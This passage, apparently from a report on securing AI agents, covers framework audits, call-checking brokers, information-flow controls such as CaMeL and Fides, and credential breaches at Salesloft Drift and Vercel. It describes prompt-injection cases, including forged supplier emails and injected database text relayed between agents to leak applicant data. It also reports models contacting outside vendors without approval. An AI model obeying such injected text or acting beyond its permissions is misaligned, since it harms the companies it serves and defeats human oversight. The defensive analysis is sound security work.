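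An agent can also overstep without an attacker. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email combined a request the assistant was allowed to fulfill with one it wasn't, such as confirming a commitment to an outside vendor. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65 of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6. When the user had stated that outside communication needed approval, the figures fell to 12 for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Clear instructions help prevent such mistakes, though they don't meet the compromised-model standard. Every assistant had a working tool for sending email, so checking only the credential would not have stopped any of these messages.

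### Two audits of agent frameworks

An agent framework is ready-made code that connects a model to tools. Two audits from 2026 examined whether popular frameworks block a hijacked model's tool calls by default. Only some of the results came from running the software.

| What was audited | Auditor | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Mellafe Zuvic | Read the code; ran LangChain with a fixed model output | An unauthorized change of payout account went through |
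| LlamaIndex | Mellafe Zuvic | Read the code; ran a similar test | Same gap |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Mellafe Zuvic | Read the public code | No check on the values in each call |
| LangGraph | Dantuluri and Sundi | Ran it with a scripted agent | Open to all four attacks considered |
| CrewAI and AutoGen | Dantuluri and Sundi | Read the code | Open to all four |
| MCP authorization | Dantuluri and Sundi | Read the specification | Partial protection against stolen tokens, none against the other three attacks |

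Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, distinguishes choosing which tools an agent may use from deciding whether it may make a particular call with particular values. All three frameworks in that audit limit which tools an agent may use, but none authorizes individual calls based on their values by default. LangChain, for example, looks up the tool the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool, so an attacker's account number would pass the check if it had the right form.

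To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool for updating a merchant's payout account, connected to a simulated payment system. A fixed output, standing in for a hijacked model, requested that the merchant's account be replaced with the attacker's, and LangChain made the change. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program that compares each call with rules an operator has written. ScopeGate blocked the call because the attacker's account wasn't in the set of permitted values. It also blocks any tool not on its list and any payment above a ceiling. For actions with lasting effects, it can also require a reference number that identifies repeated requests.

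ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls in a prepared set of attempts to get around it. This set had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number". In further tests with live models and simulated payments, a GLM-5.2 model that could read the reasons for each refusal made 29 unauthorized attempts, all of which failed. In a simulated payment service, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each attempted the forbidden payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every attempt.

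The evidence that ScopeGate doesn't block legitimate calls is weaker. It allowed all ten harmless calls in the main test, but a program that wrongly refused 20% of legitimate calls would still pass that test about 10% of the time.

Dantuluri and Sundi considered a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. They ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They graded MCP's specification in two tables, and the grades differ for key rotation, revocation and audit records, which shows how much such grading depends on judgment.

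Both audits found that LangGraph adds no authorization of its own, but not every application built with it is vulnerable. The simulated payment system in Mellafe Zuvic's test accepted any account, whereas a real one might have refused the change. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the frameworks they examined is presented as an authorization system. Neither LangChain nor LangGraph will enforce the purchasing assistant's $5,000 limit on its own, so the limit holds only if the developers add a check or the purchasing system enforces it.

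### The broker experiment

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that checks every tool call before it reaches a service. The broker issues each sub-agent a short-lived token that covers only its task and works only for that sub-agent. In the simulation described earlier, the broker cut the number of actions available to a compromised sub-agent from 8,100 to a mean of 1.5. Dantuluri and Sundi consider the exact reduction less important than the fact that the lower number doesn't depend on the size of the company's systems. If the company connected twice as many tools, a sub-agent with the broad token could perform about 16,200 actions, while one with a narrow token could still perform only those in its task.

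The broker blocked all four attacks and 11 attempts to defeat its own design. It also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, but random guesses at a cryptographic signature almost never succeed, so this result mainly shows that the code has no gross mistake. In another test, an attacker who could impersonate the sub-agent that a stolen token belonged to was able to use the token. The protection therefore depends on how reliably the company identifies its running programs.

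The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a related product called LLM Shield, but the results come from the small broker. The scenarios were synthetic and didn't use a live model, and the authors hadn't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks they audited.

### Tracking where data came from

A broker checks whether an agent may perform an action. Information-flow control also checks where the data used in the action came from and where it is going. The thief's account number came from an email, so a system that tracks where data came from can refuse to write the number to a supplier's record.

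CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that a planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted material but can't call tools. For the chair order, the program might look like this:

```python
email = find_email(sender="supplier 417", subject="quote")
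price = quarantined_model("What is the price per chair?", email)
create_order(supplier=417, item="chair", quantity=8, unit_price=price)
```

The planning model writes all three steps before anyone opens the email. Any new bank details in the email have no effect, because no step changes bank details. As the program runs, CaMeL records that the price came from the email. A company can add rules that use this record, such as requiring approval for any order above $2,500 whose price came from an outside source.

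The supplier can still lie about the price. If the program contains a choice, such as ordering from supplier 502 when supplier 417 has no chairs, the email can also determine which branch the program takes. But the email can't add a branch that the planning model didn't write.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, which works with an agent that plans one step at a time. Fides attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read it. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planning model has already seen, Fides stores it and shows the model only a name for it. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the content. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this separation in both systems to the "Dual LLM" pattern,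 which Willison proposed in 2023.

Fides can block an important action if untrusted data influenced the choice to take it. The rule can be stricter for some arguments than for others. For example, Fides might require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the body. For a change of bank details, the company would also require a trusted account number, so Fides would reject the thief's.

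The label for readers follows any data that the agent combines. Suppose the buyer and the head of purchasing may read the company's price comparison, while the buyer and supplier 417 may read that supplier's quote. Only the buyer may read a summary of both:

```text
{buyer, head of purchasing} ∩ {buyer, supplier 417} = {buyer}
```

Fides would therefore stop the assistant from emailing the summary to supplier 417. It would also stop the assistant from sending the summary to the head of purchasing until someone authorized to relax the label did so.

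This method can still leak information indirectly. If the assistant asks for quotes only when stock is low, a supplier can infer low stock from the request itself. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would block almost any outside call after the agent has used confidential data.

Fides also lets a quarantined model answer a restricted question about stored data, such as one that allows only "yes" or "no". A company's rules may then accept the answer in an important decision, because one bit can't contain a hidden instruction. Zhou and Zhang object that a single bit can decide whether confidential data leaves the company. If the question is whether supplier 417 has approved the new account, and the only source is the thief's email, "yes" is no more reliable than the email. They recommend also checking whether the source has the authority to approve the action.

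In Costa and colleagues' 2025 tests on AgentDojo, Fides stopped every attack when it had suitable rules, but some attacks succeeded when it had none. Using OpenAI's o1 with the rules in force, Fides completed 16% more tasks than a simple agent under the same kind of rules. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old.

This approach can still block legitimate requests. A request such as "order whatever the office manager asked for on Friday" requires the agent to read an email before deciding what to do, so CaMeL's planning model can't write the order in advance. Fides can let its planning model read the email, but must then refuse the order unless the company treats the manager's messages as trusted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise the same objection to isolation in general, arguing that it can make an agent ignore a genuine approval along with the forged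 ones.

### When protected agents work together

Peters-Gill and colleagues found in October 2026 that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent calls another. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the text as data. But the coordinating agent then included the text in its message to the agent that sends notifications. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the injected instruction, and the agent sent the applicants' details to the outside address as well as to Julie. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because data from an untrusted source became a trusted instruction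 when it passed from one agent to another.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of stored values that the receiving planning model can't see. The program that runs the agents' plans keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction. The researchers tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work, with 949 attack runs for each model and setup.

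| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-agent tasks that include no attacks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Switching to multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

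In these tests, CaMeL had a drawback and no measured benefit for GPT-5.5, since no attack succeeded even without it. However, the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and the emails that defeated Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how much more an attacker can achieve by revising the attacks. The argument for CaMeL is that it works even if the planning model doesn't recognize an attack, though its protection still depends on that model being trustworthy. If someone had planted a hidden trigger in the model during training, the plan itself could be malicious, and only an outside check such as ScopeGate would limit it.

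Zhou and Zhang survey other systems that extend this work. SPIDES tracks labels from parts of a web page to the agent's clicks and typing, and GAAP keeps a record of what an agent disclosed in earlier tasks. Prudentia, the system proposed in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, accounts for the rules when planning to avoid unnecessary approval requests, and separates the decision to trust a piece of data from the decision to approve an action. SafeFlow uses a model to label risks as information passes between agents, so its protection depends partly on how accurately the model labels them.

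None of these systems can determine from an email alone whether supplier 417 has changed banks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so their tests cover only attacks that change the agent's steps. If the buyer asks the assistant to update the supplier's record from its latest email, the planning model will properly include that step, and the thief's account number will pass through the step as data. A rule could block the change, but it would also block a genuine one. The company can instead let the assistant prepare the change and have an employee phone the supplier on a number recorded before the email arrived. If the supplier confirms the change, the employee enters the new details. The assistant's service account would then not need permission to edit bank details.

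## Stolen and lingering credentials and how they are revoked

A thief who has copied the purchasing assistant's credentials can send requests straight to the purchasing system without having to mislead the model with an email. These requests avoid every check the company placed between the model and its tools. The remedy is revocation, which means withdrawing a credential or permission before it expires. But somebody must first notice the theft and work out which credentials the thief has, and that person may not have the power to cancel them.

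### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies had connected Drift through OAuth to Salesforce, the online service where they kept customer records and support cases. Drift's maker, Salesloft, stored the tokens for these connections.

According to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, between March and June 2025 an attacker had access to the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing source code. The attacker downloaded code and added a guest user, then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services and took customers' OAuth tokens. With these, the attacker could query each customer's Salesforce records directly, without having to mislead the chat agent.

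In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the campaign to August 8–18 and judge that its main purpose was to collect more credentials. Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organizations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". The two accounts may be compatible, because Google's figure includes organizations that might have had no data stolen.

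Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that used Drift on its website, published a detailed timeline (in UTC) of the theft from its Salesforce account.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12, 22:14 | The attacker logs in with Drift's credential and lists the kinds of record |
| August 14 | The attacker counts accounts and users, studies how staff handle support cases and looks up the limits on requests |
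| August 16, 19:28 | The attacker counts the support cases |
| August 17, 11:11 | The attacker exports the text of the cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds, then deletes the export job |
| August 20 | Salesloft revokes Drift's Salesforce connections for all customers |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| August 25 | Cloudflare disables the Drift user account and revokes its client ID and secrets |
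| September 2 | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

The attacks stopped when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, 12 days after the campaign began. This was three days too late for Cloudflare. A faster way to revoke tokens would not have helped, because nobody had yet tried to revoke them.

A customer's Salesforce administrators could see that Drift had access and could end it. One customer, Workday, disconnected the application and invalidated its tokens on August 23. Salesloft could revoke the tokens for all customers at once, and Salesforce could disable the connection from its side. But SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably saw Drift only as an approved application and didn't consider that its tokens were in Salesloft's cloud, where a break-in would also expose their own Salesforce records.

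The customers' logs showed that the attacker's requests came from different internet addresses than genuine Drift traffic, which used a known set that Salesloft listed after the theft. If Cloudflare had accepted Drift's credential only from those known addresses, the attacker would have had to send the requests through Drift's own systems. Cloudflare now recommends such limits.

Salesloft replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. But customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves at each service.

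Salesloft also underestimated how far the theft had spread, at first announcing that customers without the Salesforce connection were unaffected. Google then found that on August 9 the attacker had used tokens from another connection, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens too, but announced this only on August 28. Elastic found that its Salesforce environment was untouched but that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts.

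### The Context.ai grant at Vercel

In June 2025, Context.ai released an "AI Office Suite" for consumers, with agents that built presentations and documents and could act in users' other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee grant this access without an administrator's approval.

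In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired a forensic firm, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

The attacker used one of those tokens to take over the employee's Workspace account, then used that account to get into the employee's Vercel account. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then reached internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables, settings that often hold API keys and database passwords. The attacker stole variables that customers hadn't marked as "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading the value later. Vercel disclosed the incident on April 19 and closed it on October 16.

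Trend Micro's timeline separates confirmed events from weaker reports and places the first use of the stolen token in March. It also includes one customer's report that OpenAI warned them on April 10 about a leaked API key, nine days before Vercel disclosed the theft. If the key leaked from Vercel, that warning was an early sign of the theft.

The employee could have seen the grant and withdrawn it. Vercel's Workspace administrators could also have found it, and Vercel has since published the application's identifier so that administrators elsewhere can check for it. Context.ai could have asked Google to revoke all its users' tokens in March, when it knew about the break-in but not the theft. Shutting down its own servers did not revoke the tokens, because Google decides whether a Workspace token works.

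An application that works while its users are away has to keep its tokens somewhere, and both companies kept them on their servers. Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that an application stores tokens there so that it can call Google's services. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft hadn't explained why the Drift tokens were in its cloud environment. The need to store tokens doesn't explain how the attacker was able to read them.

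If an outside firm supplied the purchasing assistant, the assistant's grant to the buyer's mailbox would carry the same risk. The buyer could withdraw the grant but couldn't know that someone had copied the token. The firm might discover a break-in without knowing which buyers to warn.

### Credential theft in late 2026

More recently, attackers have also stolen credentials to use AI models at the owner's expense, which Google calls LLMjacking. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) summarizes Google's early November report. In some incidents, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and at some organizations they reached $1 million before anyone revoked access. The attackers most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, including service account keys and session tokens.

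Some of these attackers then made new credentials. They obtained temporary credentials for more powerful accounts through service accounts that had permission to create tokens, or used an employee's stolen credentials to generate new access keys. If the company revokes only the credential it knows about, a key that the thief made with it may still work. The administrator of the purchasing system should therefore delete the stolen key and also check which keys and tokens the assistant's service account has created.

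*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) links the breaches at these three developer-service providers to a wave of attacks in which hackers steal AI access tokens and use AI-assisted tools.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an agent framework for offensive security work, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application uses its secret as a password at the authorization server, so anyone who has the secret can act as the application inside an organization, as the attackers' agents did. The owner has to replace the secret to stop this, because an attacker who still has it can request other tokens as the application even after a user's token is revoked.

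Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the framework and finds that it speeds up work they already did, such as scouting networks and attacking credentials. It was already careless to leave a key in public code for a week, but now that agents search for such keys, even an hour may be too long for the purchasing assistant's developers to leave one exposed.

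### Bearer and sender-constrained tokens

A bearer token works for whoever holds it. If a thief copies the purchasing assistant's token, the purchasing system can't use the token to tell the thief's requests from the assistant's. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes AI session tokens and API keys that malware had copied from people's machines and that others could reuse. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires something more than a password, such as a code from a phone. It doesn't stop the reuse of a stolen session token because the token shows that the user has already signed in, so the service doesn't require MFA again.

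A sender-constrained token works only for a holder that can also prove it has a particular key. One of OAuth's two standards for this, RFC 8705, uses mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The sign-in service puts a fingerprint of the assistant's certificate in the token, and the purchasing system rejects the token if it arrives over a connection that uses any other certificate.

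RFC 9449 defines DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", which doesn't need client certificates. It works as follows.

1. The assistant's application creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. When it requests a token, it includes the public key in a short statement signed with the private key. The sign-in service puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For every request to the purchasing system, the application signs a new statement containing the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
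4. The purchasing system checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and confirms that the statement is recent and matches the request.

The token from the earlier chair order would then contain one more claim:

```json
"cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the assistant's public key" }
```

A thief who finds this token in a log can't use it without the private key. A copied statement is also of little use, because it works for only one type of request to one address and soon expires. But the statement doesn't cover the contents of the request, so it doesn't prove that the assistant ordered eight chairs rather than eighty. The purchasing system relies on the encrypted connection to prevent changes to the order in transit.

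Mutual TLS requires the company to issue and renew certificates, and any equipment that handles encryption in front of the purchasing system must pass on the certificate details. DPoP requires neither, but the application must sign every request. Both methods need support from the sign-in service and the service that receives the token, so the company alone can't add them to its supplier directory's API key.

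Binding a token to a key does not stop a thief who steals both. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Aoki malware can steal API keys and tokens from several coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini. If an assistant kept a private key in a file next to its token, malware with access to that folder could take both. The attacker in Drift's cloud environment could likewise have taken any signing keys stored with the tokens.

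Hardware that signs without releasing the key gives better protection. Malware on the same machine may still be able to get signatures from it, but the attacker has to stay on the machine to do so. If Context.ai's tokens had been bound to keys in such hardware, shutting down its environment would probably have made the stolen tokens useless, even though Context.ai didn't know about the theft. An attacker could get around this by using DPoP keys to sign statements with future dates while still on the machine, but a service can prevent that by requiring each statement to include a fresh value that the service has supplied.

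Binding also has no effect on prompt injection, because the assistant itself sends the request, with its own token and key.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

Suppose the sign-in service issues the assistant an access token that lasts 60 minutes, and the company revokes it after 10 minutes. The token may keep working, depending on how the purchasing system checks it.

| How the purchasing system checks the token | When the token stops working |
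|---|---|
| It checks only the signature and expiry time | Minute 60, after 50 more minutes |
| It asks the sign-in service about every request | The next request after minute 10 |
| It asks the sign-in service and reuses the answer for 60 seconds | Minute 11 at the latest |
| It receives a message about the revocation | When the message arrives, or minute 60 if it never does |

Signature checks are fast because the purchasing system can do them without contacting the sign-in service. The signature proves that the sign-in service issued the token and that nobody has altered it since. Both remain true after the token is revoked, so a revoked token can still pass the check. An attacker exported Cloudflare's support cases in 202 seconds, so 50 minutes would be enough for 14 such exports in a row.

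RFC 7662 defines token introspection, in which the purchasing system sends the token to the sign-in service that issued it. The service reports whether the token is active and may also return its scope, user and expiry time. If the sign-in service is down, the purchasing system must either refuse genuine orders or accept tokens it can't check.

Reusing the result of a token check for a short time reduces the load. If an agent makes 1,000 requests a minute with one token, the purchasing system would check the token 1,000 times without a cache and about once with a 60-second cache. But if the company revokes the token one second after a check, the purchasing system will keep accepting it for another 59 seconds. That delay is probably acceptable for reading a price list, but the system could ignore the cache and check every time an agent tries to change bank details.

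With shared security-event signals, the sign-in service notifies other systems without waiting for them to query it. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one system can send signed messages about security events to others that have subscribed. A related specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines specific events, such as the end of a session. When the company cuts off the assistant, the sign-in service can send a session-ended event to the purchasing system, which should then reject the assistant's tokens.

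The purchasing system must have subscribed and must be able to match the event to the right tokens. A message can also arrive late or get lost, so tokens should still expire quickly. A sender can report only the information it has. In the Drift incident, Cloudflare could have learned from automatic signals on August 20 what it learned on August 23, but those signals couldn't have revealed the theft before Salesloft detected it.

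These delays apply to access tokens. If the company revokes only the access token, the assistant can immediately use the refresh token to get a new one. So can a thief who has the refresh token and anything else the sign-in service requires to use it. Under RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for revocation requests, a server that cancels a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant if it can, but it may leave the refresh token active when it cancels an access token. The company should therefore revoke the whole grant and check that the refresh token no longer works.

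To cut off the purchasing assistant completely, several people have to act.

| Credential | Who can cancel it | What can still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth grant to the mailbox | The buyer or the administrator of the mail system | An access token that the mail service checks only by its signature |
| Service account key | The administrator of the purchasing system | Access tokens already issued, and any other keys for the account |
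| API key for the supplier directory | Whoever manages the company's account with the directory | Any other copies of the directory's data, and any second key |

Disabling the service account is usually safer than deleting one key because it blocks all of the account's keys, but it would also stop the nightly reordering.

### Revocation when several agents share a delegation

Suppose the purchasing assistant has delegated work to a furniture agent and an electronics agent. The facilities manager uses another agent to plan an office move, and this agent has also delegated work to the furniture agent:

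```text
buyer → purchasing assistant → electronics agent
buyer → purchasing assistant → furniture agent
facilities manager → moving agent → furniture agent
```

The buyer now cancels the purchase. If the company disables everything the assistant has delegated to, the office move will also stop. If it disables only the assistant, the electronics agent may keep ordering screens.

VERA, a system covered in Zhou and Zhang's survey, defines revocation over a delegation graph in which each arrow represents one delegation. Removing an arrow revokes permission, but an agent shared by several others keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorization path to it remains valid.

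| Arrow removed | Agents that lose access | Agents that keep access |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing assistant → furniture agent | None | All four, the furniture agent only through the moving agent |
| Buyer → purchasing assistant | Purchasing assistant, electronics agent | Moving agent, furniture agent |
| Buyer → purchasing assistant, and facilities manager → moving agent | All four | None |

The company has to check for a complete path to the agent from someone entitled to grant the permission, because counting the arrows that point to the agent can give the wrong answer. Suppose the furniture and electronics agents had also delegated work to each other. After both people withdrew their permission, each agent would still have one arrow pointing to it, but no path would lead back to a person.

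When one delegation path to a shared agent ends, the remaining path should determine what the agent may do. If a buyer allowed a furniture agent to spend $5,000 and a facilities manager allowed it to spend $1,000, its limit should fall to $1,000 when the buyer's path ends. If the agent kept using its old token, it would keep the $5,000 limit.

Revoking one delegation is the right response when a project ends or a manager withdraws a request. If an attacker controls the furniture agent, the company has to revoke every delegation to it, even though this will delay the office move.

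Zhou and Zhang say such mechanisms depend on the revocation rules and on coordinating state between systems. If the electronics agent hires a subcontractor's agent and nobody records it, the graph has no arrow for the company to remove. Even if the graph is complete, the sign-in service still has to cancel the tokens, and each service will detect the change only when it next runs its own check.

### What revocation can't undo

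Revoking a credential blocks later requests but doesn't necessarily stop work that a service has already accepted. Suppose an assistant submits 30 orders for a purchasing system to process overnight, and the company revokes the assistant's token a minute later. If the system checked permission only when it accepted the batch, it will still place all 30 orders. It should record whose permission the batch depends on and check that permission again before placing each order. This follows from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. Sub-agents need the same checks because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan.

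Revoking an agent's access also doesn't delete the data it has already copied. During the Drift incident, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform as a precaution, though there was no sign of an attack on that platform. Salesloft assured customers that its AI agents, such as one that researched accounts, would continue to work with data they had already copied from customers' systems. This was useful to sales teams, but a customer who disconnects an agent because it should never have had the data must also ask its operator to delete the copies.

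If the copied data contains credentials, those must be revoked as well as the stolen token. Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted into their messages. It found no suspicious use of them but replaced them all. It also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and began replacing their secrets weekly. Vercel warned its customers to replace exposed secrets before deleting their projects or accounts, because the secrets might still give access to their production systems after the deletion.

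A delivered message can't be taken back, unlike PocketOS's deleted data, which Railway recovered. If the assistant has told supplier 417 to deliver 80 chairs, revoking the assistant's mailbox grant won't cancel the request. Someone has to call the supplier, who may already have shipped the chairs.

A request can also be in progress when the revocation takes effect. Suppose the assistant sends an order just before minute 10 and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The assistant tries again, but the purchasing system now rejects its token with error 401. This error doesn't show whether the first order went through. An employee with a separate account should look up the order's reference number before anyone orders the chairs again.

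## What agent-governance tools claim to do

Vendors claim that agent-governance tools find agents, manage their identities, limit their access or record their actions. Okta, which sells sign-in and identity software, divides the market into seven layers and expects most organizations to buy more than one specialized tool. For a company that wants to govern its purchasing assistant, the most useful distinction is where each product runs, because that determines which of the assistant's credentials the product can detect and which requests it can stop.

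### Discovery scanners

A discovery scanner looks for traces of agents, such as OAuth consents, accounts on cloud platforms and programs on employees' computers. Okta (2026) announced the general availability of Okta for AI Agents on April 30. One of the product's discovery methods uses a browser plugin to monitor managed browsers for new OAuth consents. The plugin first worked only in Chrome, but Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists the later addition of Microsoft Edge.

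This method would detect the purchasing assistant's mailbox grant if the buyer clicked "allow" in a managed browser after the company installed the plugin. It would miss the service account key that developers copied from the nightly program and the API key for the supplier directory, because neither involves a consent page. It would also miss the buyer's second agent if that agent used a connection the project tracker already had. Another kind of scanner might find the keys by searching code, or the second agent by reading the tracker's own list of agents. Geordie AI, for example, searches code, cloud services and employees' computers and maps each agent's tools and connections, according to *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* (2026), the research firm Forrester's report on a security startup competition that Geordie won.

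A scanner doesn't block anything by itself, and Okta advises buyers to ask whether a discovery product also enforces policies or leaves that to another tool. Forrester heard one finalist say in a sales pitch that a Fortune 500 customer had found more than 600 agents it didn't know about. If accurate, the figure shows that the customer's own list was incomplete, but not how many agents the scanner missed, because the pitch gave no independent total.

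### Identity directories

An identity directory gives each agent an entry with its own identity, an owner and a list of permitted connections. The directory's sign-in service then issues tokens to the agent, or refuses to. According to Okta's *Add and register AI agents*, developers create entries for custom-built agents by hand, and administrators import agents from the platforms where employees build them. Okta's *New AI release highlights* (2026) lists the platforms available at the end of July, including Amazon Bedrock, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Releasebot also lists Cursor, Snowflake, Databricks and others for October.

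Microsoft's equivalent is Entra Agent ID, part of its Entra identity service. Microsoft lists it as generally available, though the wizard for creating agent identities is still in preview. Entra Agent ID can notify managers and transfer an agent's sponsorship automatically when the sponsor changes roles or leaves. This would have solved part of the purchasing assistant's ownership problem, but only if someone had registered the assistant.

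An identity directory can stop an agent from getting a new token, but it can't block requests that don't need one of its tokens. For example, if the supplier directory accepts a fixed API key, that key still works after the assistant's Entra identity is disabled.

An agent may also have an identity in the directory without using it for its work. During the Entra preview, Microsoft warned that Copilot Studio agents used their Agent IDs to authenticate to the channels where people talked to them, but not to connectors or tools. This has partly changed. According to July 2026 documentation summarized in Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities*, new Copilot Studio agents receive Agent IDs automatically, and administrators can review their connector permissions in Entra. Reviewing those permissions still doesn't show which credential a connector presents to the purchasing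 system.

Coverage also depends on the type of agent. Microsoft is moving its agent registry into Agent 365, a broader management product that launched on May 1. A week later, *Microsoft Agent 365* (Heil, 2026) noted that the general release covered only agents acting for a particular user, while agents that run independently were still in preview. A version of the purchasing assistant that reordered stock overnight on its own account would then have been outside the general release.

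Some directories depend on others. SailPoint, which sells software for reviewing who has access to what, covers Copilot Studio agents through its connector to Entra, so the connector would not import an agent that is missing from Entra. On *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agents Management*, SailPoint's forum page for the connector's documentation, a customer asked whether the connector imports agents as accounts and whether reviewers can delete them. Both questions matter for any directory, because a list of agents is much less useful if reviewers can't act on it.

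SC Media's buyer's guide, *How to Evaluate AI Agent Security and Control Vendors*, warns that established identity vendors may treat agents like service accounts, while newer specialists may require a company to run a second identity system.

### Credential vaults and brokers

A vault stores secrets and provides them to programs when needed. IBM's *Agentic AI identity management* offers HashiCorp Vault for this, alongside IBM's identity platform, Verify. Vault can create short-lived tokens, certificates and API keys on demand, so developers don't have to put permanent ones in code. But the purchasing assistant's application still holds any credential it receives from a vault until that credential expires.

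A broker uses the credential on the agent's behalf. When the assistant looks up a supplier, a broker could work as follows.

1. The application proves its identity to the broker and asks to read supplier 417's record.
2. The broker checks whether its rules allow the request.
3. The broker adds the supplier directory's API key and sends the request on.
4. The supplier directory replies to the broker, which returns the record to the application.

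With a credential broker, the application never holds the API key. SACR's *Emerging Agentic Identity Access Platforms (AIAP)*, a report by a security research firm, distinguishes the broker's job from a directory's. The directory establishes who the agent is, and the broker decides whether to provide access for a particular action. SACR's examples include Aembit, whose gateway exchanges the agent's identity for a short-lived credential so that the agent never directly holds a permanent one.

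A broker can block every request that needs a particular credential only if it holds the sole copy. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task, so a broker would not have helped unless PocketOS had also removed that file. A thief who can impersonate an agent can ask the broker to make requests, although the broker can log these and refuse further ones.

### Gateways and checks inside the application

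A gateway is a server that an agent's tool calls pass through to reach other services. It checks each call against the company's rules, then forwards or refuses it. If the rules include the $5,000 limit and the call states the total, the gateway can refuse a $6,000 order. When Okta released Okta for AI Agents, it described its Agent Gateway as a future feature. By October 2026, it listed the gateway among current features.

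A gateway misses agents that run inside business applications, because such an agent can read a customer record and comment on it without sending anything outside the application. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) gives the examples of Claude in Salesforce, Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Workday's own agents. A gateway also misses the buyer's second agent, which runs on the project tracker's servers. The company depends on whatever settings and logs the tracker's maker provides to control that agent.

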